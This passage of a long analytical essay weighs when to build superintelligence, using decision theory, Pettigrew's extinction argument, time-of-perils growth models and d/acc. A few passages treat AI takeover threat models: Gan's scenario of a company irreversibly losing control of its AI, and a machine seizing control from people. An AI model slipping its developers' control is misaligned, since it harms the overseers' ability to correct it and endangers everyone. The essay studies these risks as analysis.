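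The sum is so large because the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption in this model. The declining value of wealth, with γ at 2, lowers the sum slightly because each extra dollar people give up for safety hurts them more than the last. With γ at 1 and the same value of life, optimal spending would be about 18% of GDP. Jones gives no weight here to people not yet born. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

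He then varies the assumptions in ten million simulations, with extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. It is zero in a third of them, either because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. In the main example, people should spend nothing if safety research is only a fifth as effective as he assumes.

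Nobody has measured how effective spending on AI safety is. Jones's figure for what a year's GDP would achieve is a guess, as are his estimates of the yearly risks, and no country has spent close to that much on AI safety. The first few billion dollars would presumably do more good than the last few trillion, and would provide some evidence about what further spending might achieve.

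## Does caution about risk always favour going slower?

In Jones's model, people refuse large gambles because γ makes extra wealth worth less to them as they get richer. But a person might also be cautious about welfare itself. Suppose a woman can have 60 units of welfare for certain, or a gamble with a 70% chance of 100 units and a 30% chance of nothing. The units measure how good her life is, so 100 is twice as good as 50. The gamble's expected utility is 70, so anyone who maximizes expected utility has to take it, but plenty of sensible people would prefer the 60.

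The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks they can be rational to do so. In the standard theory, a choice depends on utilities and probabilities. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds the person's attitude to risk as a third component, and calls the result risk-weighted expected utility. To calculate it, list the possible outcomes from the worst, u₁, to the best. The person is sure of getting at least u₁, so start there. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

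u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the chance of getting u₂ or better, p₃ the chance of getting u₃ or better, and so on. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². For her the gamble scores 0.7² × 100 = 49, so she takes the 60. She scores a gamble as if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result, since the chance of winning both times is 49%.

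This differs from γ because it can account for choices that no utility curve can explain. The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of such choices in 1953, and *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives a version of it. Someone prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the same benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. She also prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. If she maximizes expected utility, the first preference requires the large benefit to be worth less than twice as much as the small one, and the second requires it to be worth more than twice as much. With r(p) = p², both preferences make sense if the large benefit is, say, ten times as good.

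Buchak doesn't think everyone has to be cautious. As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she agrees that people who maximize expected utility have rational preferences, but she thinks some other people do too.

When the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, her theory usually favours caution in the everyday sense. With r(p) = p², Bostrom's 97% cut-off falls to about 83%, and Jones's 7.1% cut-off for infinite wealth falls to about 3.6%. But in both models, extinction is the worst possible outcome, and only a launch can cause it.

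### When extinction looks like the safe option

A long future might be worse than no future. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, in which most people live in misery. Extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected utility of +20, but with r(p) = p² it scores

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28

so a cautious person would rate extinction above it.

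Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, develops this into an argument against longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-term future is the most urgent priority. He assumes for the sake of argument that a future's goodness is its total pleasure minus its total pain. He then compares donating to two imaginary charities, one that works to prevent extinction and one that works to end humanity peacefully and painlessly.

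His revised paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022), uses the values and probabilities below. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column, calculated from Buchak's formula, shows the weight each future gets from someone with r(p) = p^1.5. Such a person would accept 35 units for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

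| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Something in between | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but after adjusting for risk it gets only about a fifth as much weight. Humanity's prospects therefore have a risk-weighted score of about −10¹², although their expected utility is about +10¹⁴. On these figures, a moderately cautious person should give to the charity that works to bring about a peaceful end for humanity.

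Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to do this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and hopes the argument will make people think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions.

Even someone who accepts his reasoning shouldn't assume that a little more extinction risk is welcome. Go back to the example in which survival scores −28, and suppose that launching AI early adds a 20% chance of extinction without changing the odds for survivors. There is now a 48% chance of +100, a 20% chance of 0 and a 32% chance of −100, which scores about −31. So certain extinction would score better than survival, but a 20% chance of it makes the score worse, because it takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. In this example the chance of extinction has to exceed 46% before she prefers it to no chance at all. (With Pettigrew's figures even a small increase in the chance of extinction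 raises the score, since the happy future has so little weight to lose.)

### Replies to Pettigrew

Some people will reject the weighting. In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) calls expected utility theory the "reigning orthodoxy". Cautious people can also seem to defeat their own purposes. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. The odds are even, and being slightly cautious, she chooses the sure 49. The next day she faces a similar choice, except that the risky reserve now has 100 other species if the migration *has* started. She again chooses the sure 49, for a total of 98. If she had gambled both times, she would have been certain to see 100.

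Pettigrew replies that if she had known about both trips, she would have planned them together and gambled twice. If she hadn't known, she made no mistake, because new information can also lead people who maximize expected utility into pairs of bets that are sure to lose. This answer seems good for birdwatching but is harder to apply to humanity, because nobody can list all the gambles our descendants will face and plan them together.

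Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another odd result. Their example has two planets, ours and one we can't reach. There is a 70% chance that both civilizations become utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², a single civilization scores −2, so a cautious person would prefer each planet to be empty. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for an even chance of technology that would let it prevent civilization on the other planet as well. Waiting can only help her get what she wants, yet it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for ending humanity now. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon Buchak's theory.

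The numbers are easier to challenge. In the simple example, survival is better than extinction once the chance of a good future exceeds 71%. Pettigrew shows that his revised result holds whatever the chance of extinction, but it depends heavily on the chance of misery. If a billion miserable years had a probability of 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and everything else stayed the same, his moderately cautious donor should try to prevent extinction, and I doubt that anyone can tell those two probabilities apart.

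Another weakness of his original version is that a donation to hasten extinction takes the same amount of probability from every other future, which cuts the chance of misery by a fifth but the chance of lasting happiness by only 0.02%. If the donation reduced both chances by the same proportion, as in the revised version, the original figures would favour preventing extinction.

The result also depends on what one values. Someone might think that art and science are good in themselves, beyond the pleasure they bring, so a happy future is better than Pettigrew's total of pleasure implies. For the donor with r(p) = p^1.5, the result reverses if this makes the happy future about three times as good, but with r(p) = p^1.6, even eight times isn't enough. Someone might also think that the existence of intelligent beings is good however they live. Pettigrew finds this less plausible because he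 thinks people value humanity for what it might achieve, and in the miserable future it achieves none of that.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply more practically that a person who fears a miserable future should work to make it less likely, for instance by preventing permanent totalitarianism or ending factory farming. If the chance of misery falls by some amount, it is better for the chance of a good future to rise by that amount than for the chance of extinction to do so. They also doubt that a peaceful extinction is possible, since it would require everyone to stop having children. The realistic routes to extinction, which they say include hurrying the development of advanced AI, would also make misery more likely. For example, a machine might take control from people without killing them.

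So Pettigrew's argument does little to help accelerationists. It weakens the case for a delay that would only prevent extinction. But if AI is a likely route to lasting misery, perhaps by letting a dictator watch everyone, caution favours delay more strongly than before. If enforcing a delay is the more likely route to tyranny, as Thiel believes, caution favours speed.

### Whose caution should count?

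Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously when others could be harmed. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They are equally keen to reach the summit and equally afraid of injury, but three are cautious enough to prefer turning back. The leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although the other five would go on.

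Buchak's own rule is stricter. She thinks that people who don't know the risk attitude of the person they are choosing for should assume he is as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. Pettigrew objects that the decision would then depend on an attitude the person may be very unlikely to have. He gives cautious people extra weight instead of a veto, so a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable citizens think the danger too great. Since most people seem to be somewhat cautious, he expects that a decision about humanity's future should be cautious too.

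Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers case differently. They think we naturally object to going on because it would expose people to serious injury without their consent. This also explains why it is fine to give a cautious friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the worst that can happen is that she wins nothing. If they are right, the hikers case doesn't support Pettigrew's conclusion, because ending humanity would do far greater harm to people who hadn't consented.

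Future people create a further difficulty, because present choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a couple who can have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be sure of a satisfactory life, and would grow up loving risk. If the couple go by the risk attitude of whichever child they have, they should have chosen the other. The date superintelligence arrives would also affect who is born, and perhaps how those people feel about risk.

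In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), Mogensen argues that no known method of combining people's attitudes solves this problem. A method that respects everyone when the population is fixed gives unacceptable results when the choice affects who exists. Pettigrew combines total utilitarianism with Buchak's reasons for deferring to others' risk attitudes, and in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) he acknowledges that Mogensen has found a tension between the two. Pettigrew's argument is stronger for people already alive, whose attitudes don't depend on the decision, but they have far less reason to worry about a billion years of misery.

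### Preparing for the worst

Some people want a simpler rule than Buchak's, such as maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If launching AI might kill everyone and waiting couldn't, maximin favours waiting, however small the risk. But everyone could also die while waiting, from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI that somebody launches later. The worst outcome is then the same either way, so maximin gives no guidance. This holds even if launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone and waiting has a one-in-a-million chance, because the rule ignores probabilities.

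The precautionary principle, which Andreessen blames for the lack of nuclear power, has a similar problem. If people should hold back AI until someone has shown that it is safe, they should presumably also hold back a worldwide ban until someone has shown that the ban is safe, and nobody has shown either. The principle favours delay only if one assumes that waiting is harmless or needs no justification. Few people would insist on that assumption if an asteroid were approaching and only a superintelligence could deflect it.

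Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* offers her theory as an alternative that gives extra weight to bad outcomes but still counts the downsides of precaution. Suppose launching now has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0. Waiting cuts the risk to 6%, but the good outcome is then worth only 95, because some people die before it arrives. Launching has the higher expected utility, 90 against 89.3. But if a cautious person weights the good outcome by the square of its probability, r(p) = p², waiting scores higher, 84 against 81. If waiting lowered the good outcome to 90, even this cautious person should launch. Her caution favours delay only when the lower chance of extinction outweighs what is lost by waiting.

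### Unknown probabilities

Estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely that some people are cautious mainly because nobody knows the right figure. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this kind of caution in 1961. In his example, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people choose the urn with the known mixture when offered a prize for drawing red. They choose it again when the prize is for drawing black, so they are avoiding unknown odds rather than acting on a belief that the other urn has too few red balls.

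A person who feels this way might judge each option by the least favourable probability she considers reasonable. Suppose she thinks that launching AI now carries a 1% to 30% risk of extinction. Ten years of research would halve both figures, but other dangers during those years would carry their own extinction risk of 0% to 10%. On the least favourable figures, launching now has a 30% risk and waiting about 24%, so she waits. If the risk from other dangers might be as high as 20%, waiting has a 32% risk, and she launches.

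Her dislike of unknown odds therefore favours delay only if she understands the dangers of waiting better than the dangers of AI. She does understand natural disasters better, but she knows much less about whether a long pause would lead to war or secret development. Delay looks better if people spend it on tests that narrow the range of possible risk from AI. If the tests showed the risk was at most 5%, she could launch with far less worry, and if they showed it was at least 25%, she would have a much better reason to wait.

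But the answer depends on which probabilities she considers reasonable. An opponent of AI can raise the top of the range by describing one more way that a launch could go wrong, and an accelerationist can do the same for a pause. Unless they have evidence for their ranges, each will find that caution supports what they already believed.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Other cautious people distrust arguments that depend on a tiny chance of something enormous. Pettigrew compares two donations. One has a 90% chance of saving ten children from malaria, each of whom would live another 70 years, for an expected gain of 630 years of life. The other reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million billion. Since a billion-year future could contain about 10¹⁹ years of human life, the expected gain is at least 9,000 years. Many people would still choose to save the children, because the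 other donation will almost certainly achieve nothing.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider the worry that their view depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. This would weaken the total utilitarian case for delay, in which reducing extinction risk by one in a billion can justify waiting a year. If waiting reduced the risk by no more than that, ignoring the reduction would favour speed, because the deaths during the year are nearly certain. The limit would also rule out some arguments for speed, such as a total utilitarian argument for hurrying progress because there is a tiny chance that humanity's end date is fixed.

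The limit doesn't affect larger risks, and the most alarming estimates of AI risk don't depend on tiny probabilities. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a year's delay would lower that to 4.9%, both the 5% risk and the 0.1-point reduction are far above one in a million. The earlier threshold of 1 in 13,000, for people who count only those now alive, is also well above the limit.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the probability of the outcome or to the difference one makes to it. Suppose a delay would lower a 5% risk by one in a billion. Someone who ignores only tiny risks should still count that improvement, because the risk itself is large. Ignoring tiny differences can let a serious risk build up when many people do it. If a thousand companies each take a separate one-in-two-million risk of causing extinction, and each ignores it, together they create a risk of about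 1 in 2,000.

Pettigrew's argument is also vulnerable to such a limit. If the limit were 1 in a million, his donor would ignore the miserable future, which has a probability of 1 in 10 million, but not the happy one, at 1 in 100,000, so she should try to prevent extinction. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, she would ignore both, but she should still try to prevent extinction because the remaining future, which is good but not wonderful, would be better.

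## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Faster progress would shorten people's exposure to some dangers, such as nuclear war, and leave them less prepared for others.

Accumulating risk builds up for as long as a society stays in a dangerous condition. Each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to fire, one of them might start a war by mistake, and forty such years are about twice as dangerous as twenty. Threshold risk comes from taking a particular step, and people run it once. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, and nobody has had to worry about it since. (Economists call the first state risk and the second transition risk.)

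Faster progress reduces accumulating risk if it gets people out of the dangerous condition sooner, but it may increase threshold risk by leaving less time to prepare. Superintelligence involves both kinds of risk, since launching it might kill everyone, but a successful launch might end wars and pandemics.

### When to cross the threshold

Suppose humanity has a 0.2% chance of dying out each year, and a successful launch would remove that danger for good. A launch today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and each year of preparation would remove a tenth of whatever risk remained. Waiting one year then lowers the threshold risk by 2 percentage points. It costs only 0.16 points, which is the 0.2% chance of extinction during the year times the 80% chance that a launch would have succeeded. If *P* is the threshold risk and *m* the yearly background risk, people should wait as long as

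yearly fall in *P* > *m* × (1 − *P*)

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits this condition to Damon Binder and to Bostrom. Bostrom's version for people alive today has nearly the same form, but his *m* is a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, whereas Binder's is humanity's chance of dying out. The best delay in this case is therefore eight months for Bostrom, who uses a death rate of 2.5%, and 22 years for Binder, who uses a background risk of 0.2%.

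| Yearly background risk | Share of threshold risk removed each year | Best delay | Threshold risk at launch | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 5.6 years | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 22 years | 2% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 18 years | 17% | 19.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 7.4 years | 9% | 16% |

In the third row, eighteen years of waiting improve humanity's chances by less than half a percentage point, because preparation achieves so little.

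The rule depends only on whether humanity survives in the long run. If the background risk never fell, extinction would eventually be certain, so under the rule people should launch at some point even if the threshold risk stayed at 90%. But with a background risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would last another 500 years on average, and most people would presumably prefer that to a 90% chance of dying immediately.

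Governments may also use the wrong *m*. A government that sees a 5% chance each year of being conquered might use 5% as *m* and launch once the threshold risk fell below about a third, even though humanity as a whole should wait until that risk fell to 2%. Safety research that cut the threshold risk from 40% to 30% could then backfire, because it would lead this government to launch.

A delay also has to include some preparation if it is to reduce the risk. Gan models the 18 months in which AI might go from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly everything. If a company makes the same advances more slowly, each new model is as dangerous to create as before, and the existing models have more time to cause a disaster. Safety research can lower both risks. In Gan's scenario, a company going at full speed has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of its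 AI. If it delays its schedule to devote all its computing power to safety research, then follows that schedule while putting spare computing power into more safety research, the chance falls to 8%.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The loss isn't larger because the company's computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan takes the scenario's figures from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

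### The time of perils

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster economic growth might be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument in a revised paper with the same title, partly because the philosopher David Thorstad had complained that people asserted that we live in a time of perils without defending the claim.

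In the simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose a society spends 50 years at a stage where the risk is 0.1% a year and another 50 at a stage where it is 0.4%, and is then permanently safe. The yearly risks add up to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the chance of survival is *e* to the power of −0.25, or 78%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the society would spend 25 years at each stage, the total would halve, and the chance of survival would rise to 88%.

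People living through the faster version would leave the more dangerous stage 50 years sooner, though they might think speed had been a mistake because they would also enter it 25 years sooner. If they stopped at the first stage instead, they would face a 0.1% risk every year forever, which would make catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back often enough, they would presumably not survive.

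The argument requires the risk to eventually fall towards zero. If it never does, humanity is doomed at any ordinary rate of progress, and faster progress may only bring the catastrophe forward, as in Ord's case where progress itself causes humanity's end.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall. In their second model, technology makes life more dangerous, but people can give up some consumption to make it safer. They write the yearly risk as

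δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, *x* is the share of that maximum they actually consume, and δ̄ is a constant. They might give up the rest for safety by paying for pandemic detection, or by banning a cheap but risky production method. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology doubled could therefore keep its old standard of living, put all the new wealth into safety, and face half the old risk.

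Poor people would be reluctant to give up consumption for safety, because they need it to live. As they grow richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have a better life to lose, so they become more willing to give some up. In the model, people at first give up nothing, and the risk rises along with technology. Later they give up more and more, and the risk falls. Economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution, which rises as countries industrialize and falls once they can afford to clean up. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which societies increasingly choose safety over growth seem consistent with the data.

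The main example begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year, to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The annual risk peaks at a little under 0.2% around the middle of this century, then falls slowly, eventually by only 0.4% a year, so about nine tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

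Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the yearly risk halves each time the number of years doubles. The years from 100 to 200 are then about as dangerous in total as the years from 200 to 400, so the yearly risks add up without limit. Below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. Technology must also keep growing fast enough that people become willing to pay for safety in time. With the example's figures, it must multiply more than 32-fold each time the number of years doubles.

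A high γ made people more cautious in Jones's models, but it is the reason for going faster in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Both results follow from the fact that each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. They differ because people can spend their wealth on safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model but not in Jones's.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that technology leaps forward by ten years today, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for skipping a decade of danger, and it would disappear if the leap also involved a one-off extinction risk of just over 1%. If Scott Alexander's estimate of 20 percentage points for a careful, unhurried safety team is even roughly right, time to prepare for AI matters far more than getting through the time of perils a few years sooner.

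### When the dangers depend on speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from *making* discoveries, as when a laboratory experiments with a new virus. Doing the experiments twice as fast halves the number of years people are exposed to the risk. If the yearly risk doubles, the total is unchanged. If it quadruples, perhaps because tired researchers make more mistakes, the total doubles.

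Safety spending can reverse this second result, since faster progress gives people more reason to protect themselves. Monitoring a city's sewage for new diseases, for example, costs about the same whether it guards against accidents at one laboratory or ten. Faster progress can then reduce the total risk even if it raises the yearly risk more than proportionally. But in the model this holds only once people are already giving up consumption for safety, which they don't do until about mid-century in the main example. It also depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once, unlike protective equipment, which each laboratory needs separately.

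In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business website, concludes from this paper that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk. This overstates the finding, because the safest rate could be above zero and still be lower than the present rate. Someone who wants faster progress has to show that the present rate is below the safest one.

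### When governments choose badly

The model also assumes that a single planner chooses the best level of safety for society as a whole. This planner may care little about the distant future, but she takes everyone's safety into account and has no rivals. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and will do so however rich they are. A rich country can spend more on both safety and missiles. Companies have a similar problem, because one that delays a dangerous product bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

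Some evidence suggests that government policy is far from the best available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade would cut that decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would remove about a twentieth of the risk and cost about 0.06% of the world's consumption. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent roughly $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or about $1.40 for every million dollars people consumed. His figure excludes the cost of regulations and most spending on ordinary disasters, so the true total is probably much higher, but these estimates still suggest that cheap protection is available.

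In the model with two 50-year stages, going faster lowered the total risk even though nobody spent anything on safety, so bad policy alone doesn't make speed dangerous. Speed becomes dangerous when protection improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technological progress. Treaties, courts and trust between governments, for example, may take decades to build however quickly laboratories work.

An example adapted from the paper shows how bad this can be. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, rises in proportion to technology, and falls with the square of the number of years people have had to build institutions. If technology doubles each time the number of years quadruples, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows eightfold each time the number of years quadruples, the sum of the risks grows without limit. Humanity has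 an even chance of lasting another 1,300 years and is certain to be destroyed eventually.

AI could produce this kind of mismatch. If it compressed fifty years of discoveries into five, voters and regulators would have only five years to respond, and most people might not yet feel any richer. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI's values might also become fixed before people realized that growth was putting them in danger. A richer society would then be willing to spend more on safety, but it would be too late for the spending to help.

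In slides for a talk on AI, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that anyone who prefers faster AI on these grounds must believe that AI will speed up technology across the board, that the danger depends mainly on which technologies exist or rises not much faster than the pace of discovery, and that governments will balance safety against consumption well. Many people who fear AI would deny all three. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or on whether to slow particular kinds of it. In the model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to regulate severely sooner.

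One reader in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worries that the peak of the curve may be too high to cross, and suggests spending a larger share on safety without slowing growth. In the model, a high peak makes a quick crossing more valuable, but the suggestion is still good. In the example with two 50-year stages, halving the risk in the second stage would raise the chance of survival from 78% to 86%, nearly as much as going through both stages twice as fast.

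### Speeding up protection alone

So far, acceleration has meant bringing every technology forward together. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, such as vaccines relative to techniques for making viruses deadlier. Aschenbrenner's first model includes this idea, because the yearly risk depends on two kinds of goods:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε ÷ H^β

*C* is everything people consume and *H* is "safety goods", such as laboratory protection and better locks on nuclear weapons. If ε is 1.2 and β is 1, tenfold growth in both *C* and *H* raises the risk by nearly 60%, while tenfold growth in *H* alone cuts it by 90%. Aschenbrenner calls the gap between ε and β the fragility of the world. If the gap is too wide and research gets harder too quickly, no amount of spending can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

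Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has turned differential development into a political programme. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay does great harm. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that companies seeking profit won't find the right direction on their own. New technology often repairs the damage done by old technology, but only when people work to make that happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of work by people worried about the climate.

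Buterin calls his alternative to e/acc "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Like Thiel, he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a few people enormous power. People may feel they need an authority that watches everyone if weapons are easy to make and hard to stop, but easy defence lets them leave each other alone. His example is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and often regarded as unusually free. He also ran online polls asking whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years, and was surprised that large majorities chose the delay, whoever the monopolist was.

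Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, gives examples of progress:

- Open-source vaccines, which anyone may study and make.
- Cleaner indoor air, which reduces the spread of airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.
- Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful.
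- Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.
- ZK-SNARKs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove she is over 18, say, without revealing who she is.

80,000 Hours reports that Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, considers defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. It also reports that Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator he co-founded, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

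None of these inventions would stop a hostile superintelligence, but they could make it safer to delay building one. If vaccines and clean air halved the background risk in the earlier example, from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, the best delay would grow from 22 years to about 28, and the total risk would fall from 6% to about 4%.

### Which side does an invention help?

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a thief break in. Giving it to the company a month earlier might prevent break-ins, if customers install the repairs in time. Research that makes a virus more infectious in order to prepare a vaccine could also help someone who wants to use the virus as a weapon. Even a purely defensive technology can encourage an attack, since a country with a perfect missile shield could strike first without fearing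 retaliation.

AI safety research has the same problem. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes them less likely to say harmful things, but it also makes them more useful, which attracts customers and money for building more capable ones.

The side effects can easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose a project makes a protective technology arrive ten years early, and the technology halves a risk of 0.4% a year. That removes 2 percentage points of total risk. If the project also makes a weapon that adds 0.4% a year arrive five years early, the gain disappears. And if the project's supporters have only a 60% chance of being right about which side it helps, and the project adds 2 points of risk when they are wrong, the average gain falls from 2 points to 0.4.

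The effects of some technologies are easier to guess than those of others. Air filters are hard to turn into a weapon, and they work without anyone having to predict the next disease. The label "d/acc" covers much more than defences like these. The programme for a 2024 summit, Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel*, lists longevity and decentralized AI alongside defence against disease. Longer lives may be very good, but they don't obviously protect anyone from attack. Decentralized AI would make it harder for one government to control everyone, but it might also make it easier for a terrorist to get help with a virus.

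Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, likes Buterin's essay but notes that it doesn't specify how markets would have to change. Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, even those who paid nothing, so a company selling air filters can't collect most of what they are worth. Governments could pay for such things, or tax dangerous activities as some tax carbon. Nielsen also observes that progress sometimes means giving up a technology. People largely abandoned asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even though both were profitable.

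Ord suggests that people might need to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delay scientific, technological and economic progress. He says he would be unhappy to reach that conclusion, because he is an optimist by nature. For example, if advancing all progress by a year is worth −10 and advancing only the protective part is worth +4, then advancing the rest is worth −14.

Buterin is uneasy about slowing even one sector, since the others depend on it. Yet ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article* (2025) reports that his 2025 essay proposes making AI developers and users legally responsible for harm and giving the world the ability to impose a "soft pause" that would cut available computing power by 90–99%. Such a pause would slow the AI systems designing vaccines as well as the ones he fears.

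## Do attitudes to risk explain who wants AI to go faster?

Caution alone can divide people who agree on everything else, but it doesn't follow that those who want to hurry AI are bold and those who want to wait are timid. The table compares what some of the main writers have said, using Andreessen's manifesto, Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, Buterin's essays, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and two essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), from September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from the end of November.

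| | Chance of catastrophe | Benefits expected | Whose welfare counts | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Not stated; calls "existential risk" a demoralizing idea | A solution to any material problem | People, in growing numbers; weight of future people not stated | Opposes the precautionary principle; limit not stated |
| Amodei | No fixed figure; good choices can make it "very small" | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years, much faster growth | Humanity; weight of future people not stated | Puts "caution over speed"; limit not stated |
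| Bostrom | A variable, from 1% to 99% | Perhaps 1,400 years of healthy life | People now alive | Maximizes expected years of life, in some versions with mild caution (γ = 0.26) |
| Buterin | Serious, but no figure of his own | Very large; even a decade's delay does great harm | Humanity; weight of future people not stated | Fears both catastrophe and concentrated power; limit not stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to certain with today's methods | None if everyone dies | Everyone alive; weight of future people not stated | Not stated, and hardly needed |

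Only Bostrom quantifies his caution. Andreessen attacks precaution and Amodei recommends prudence, but neither says how much risk he would accept. Their writings therefore don't show whether Andreessen is more willing to take risks than Amodei or just thinks AI is safer.

### Swapping estimates

Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about facts, in particular whether anyone can test a superintelligence before it is too late. If he came to believe that launching one had a 99% chance of killing everyone, waiting would be better under his model even if safety research was achieving nothing, because a launch would give people 14 years of life on average (1% of 1,400), compared with the 40 they have now. It is harder to tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares would change their advice if they accepted Bostrom's estimate of the risk, because they object to building superintelligence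 with today's methods and don't say what risk they would accept with better ones.

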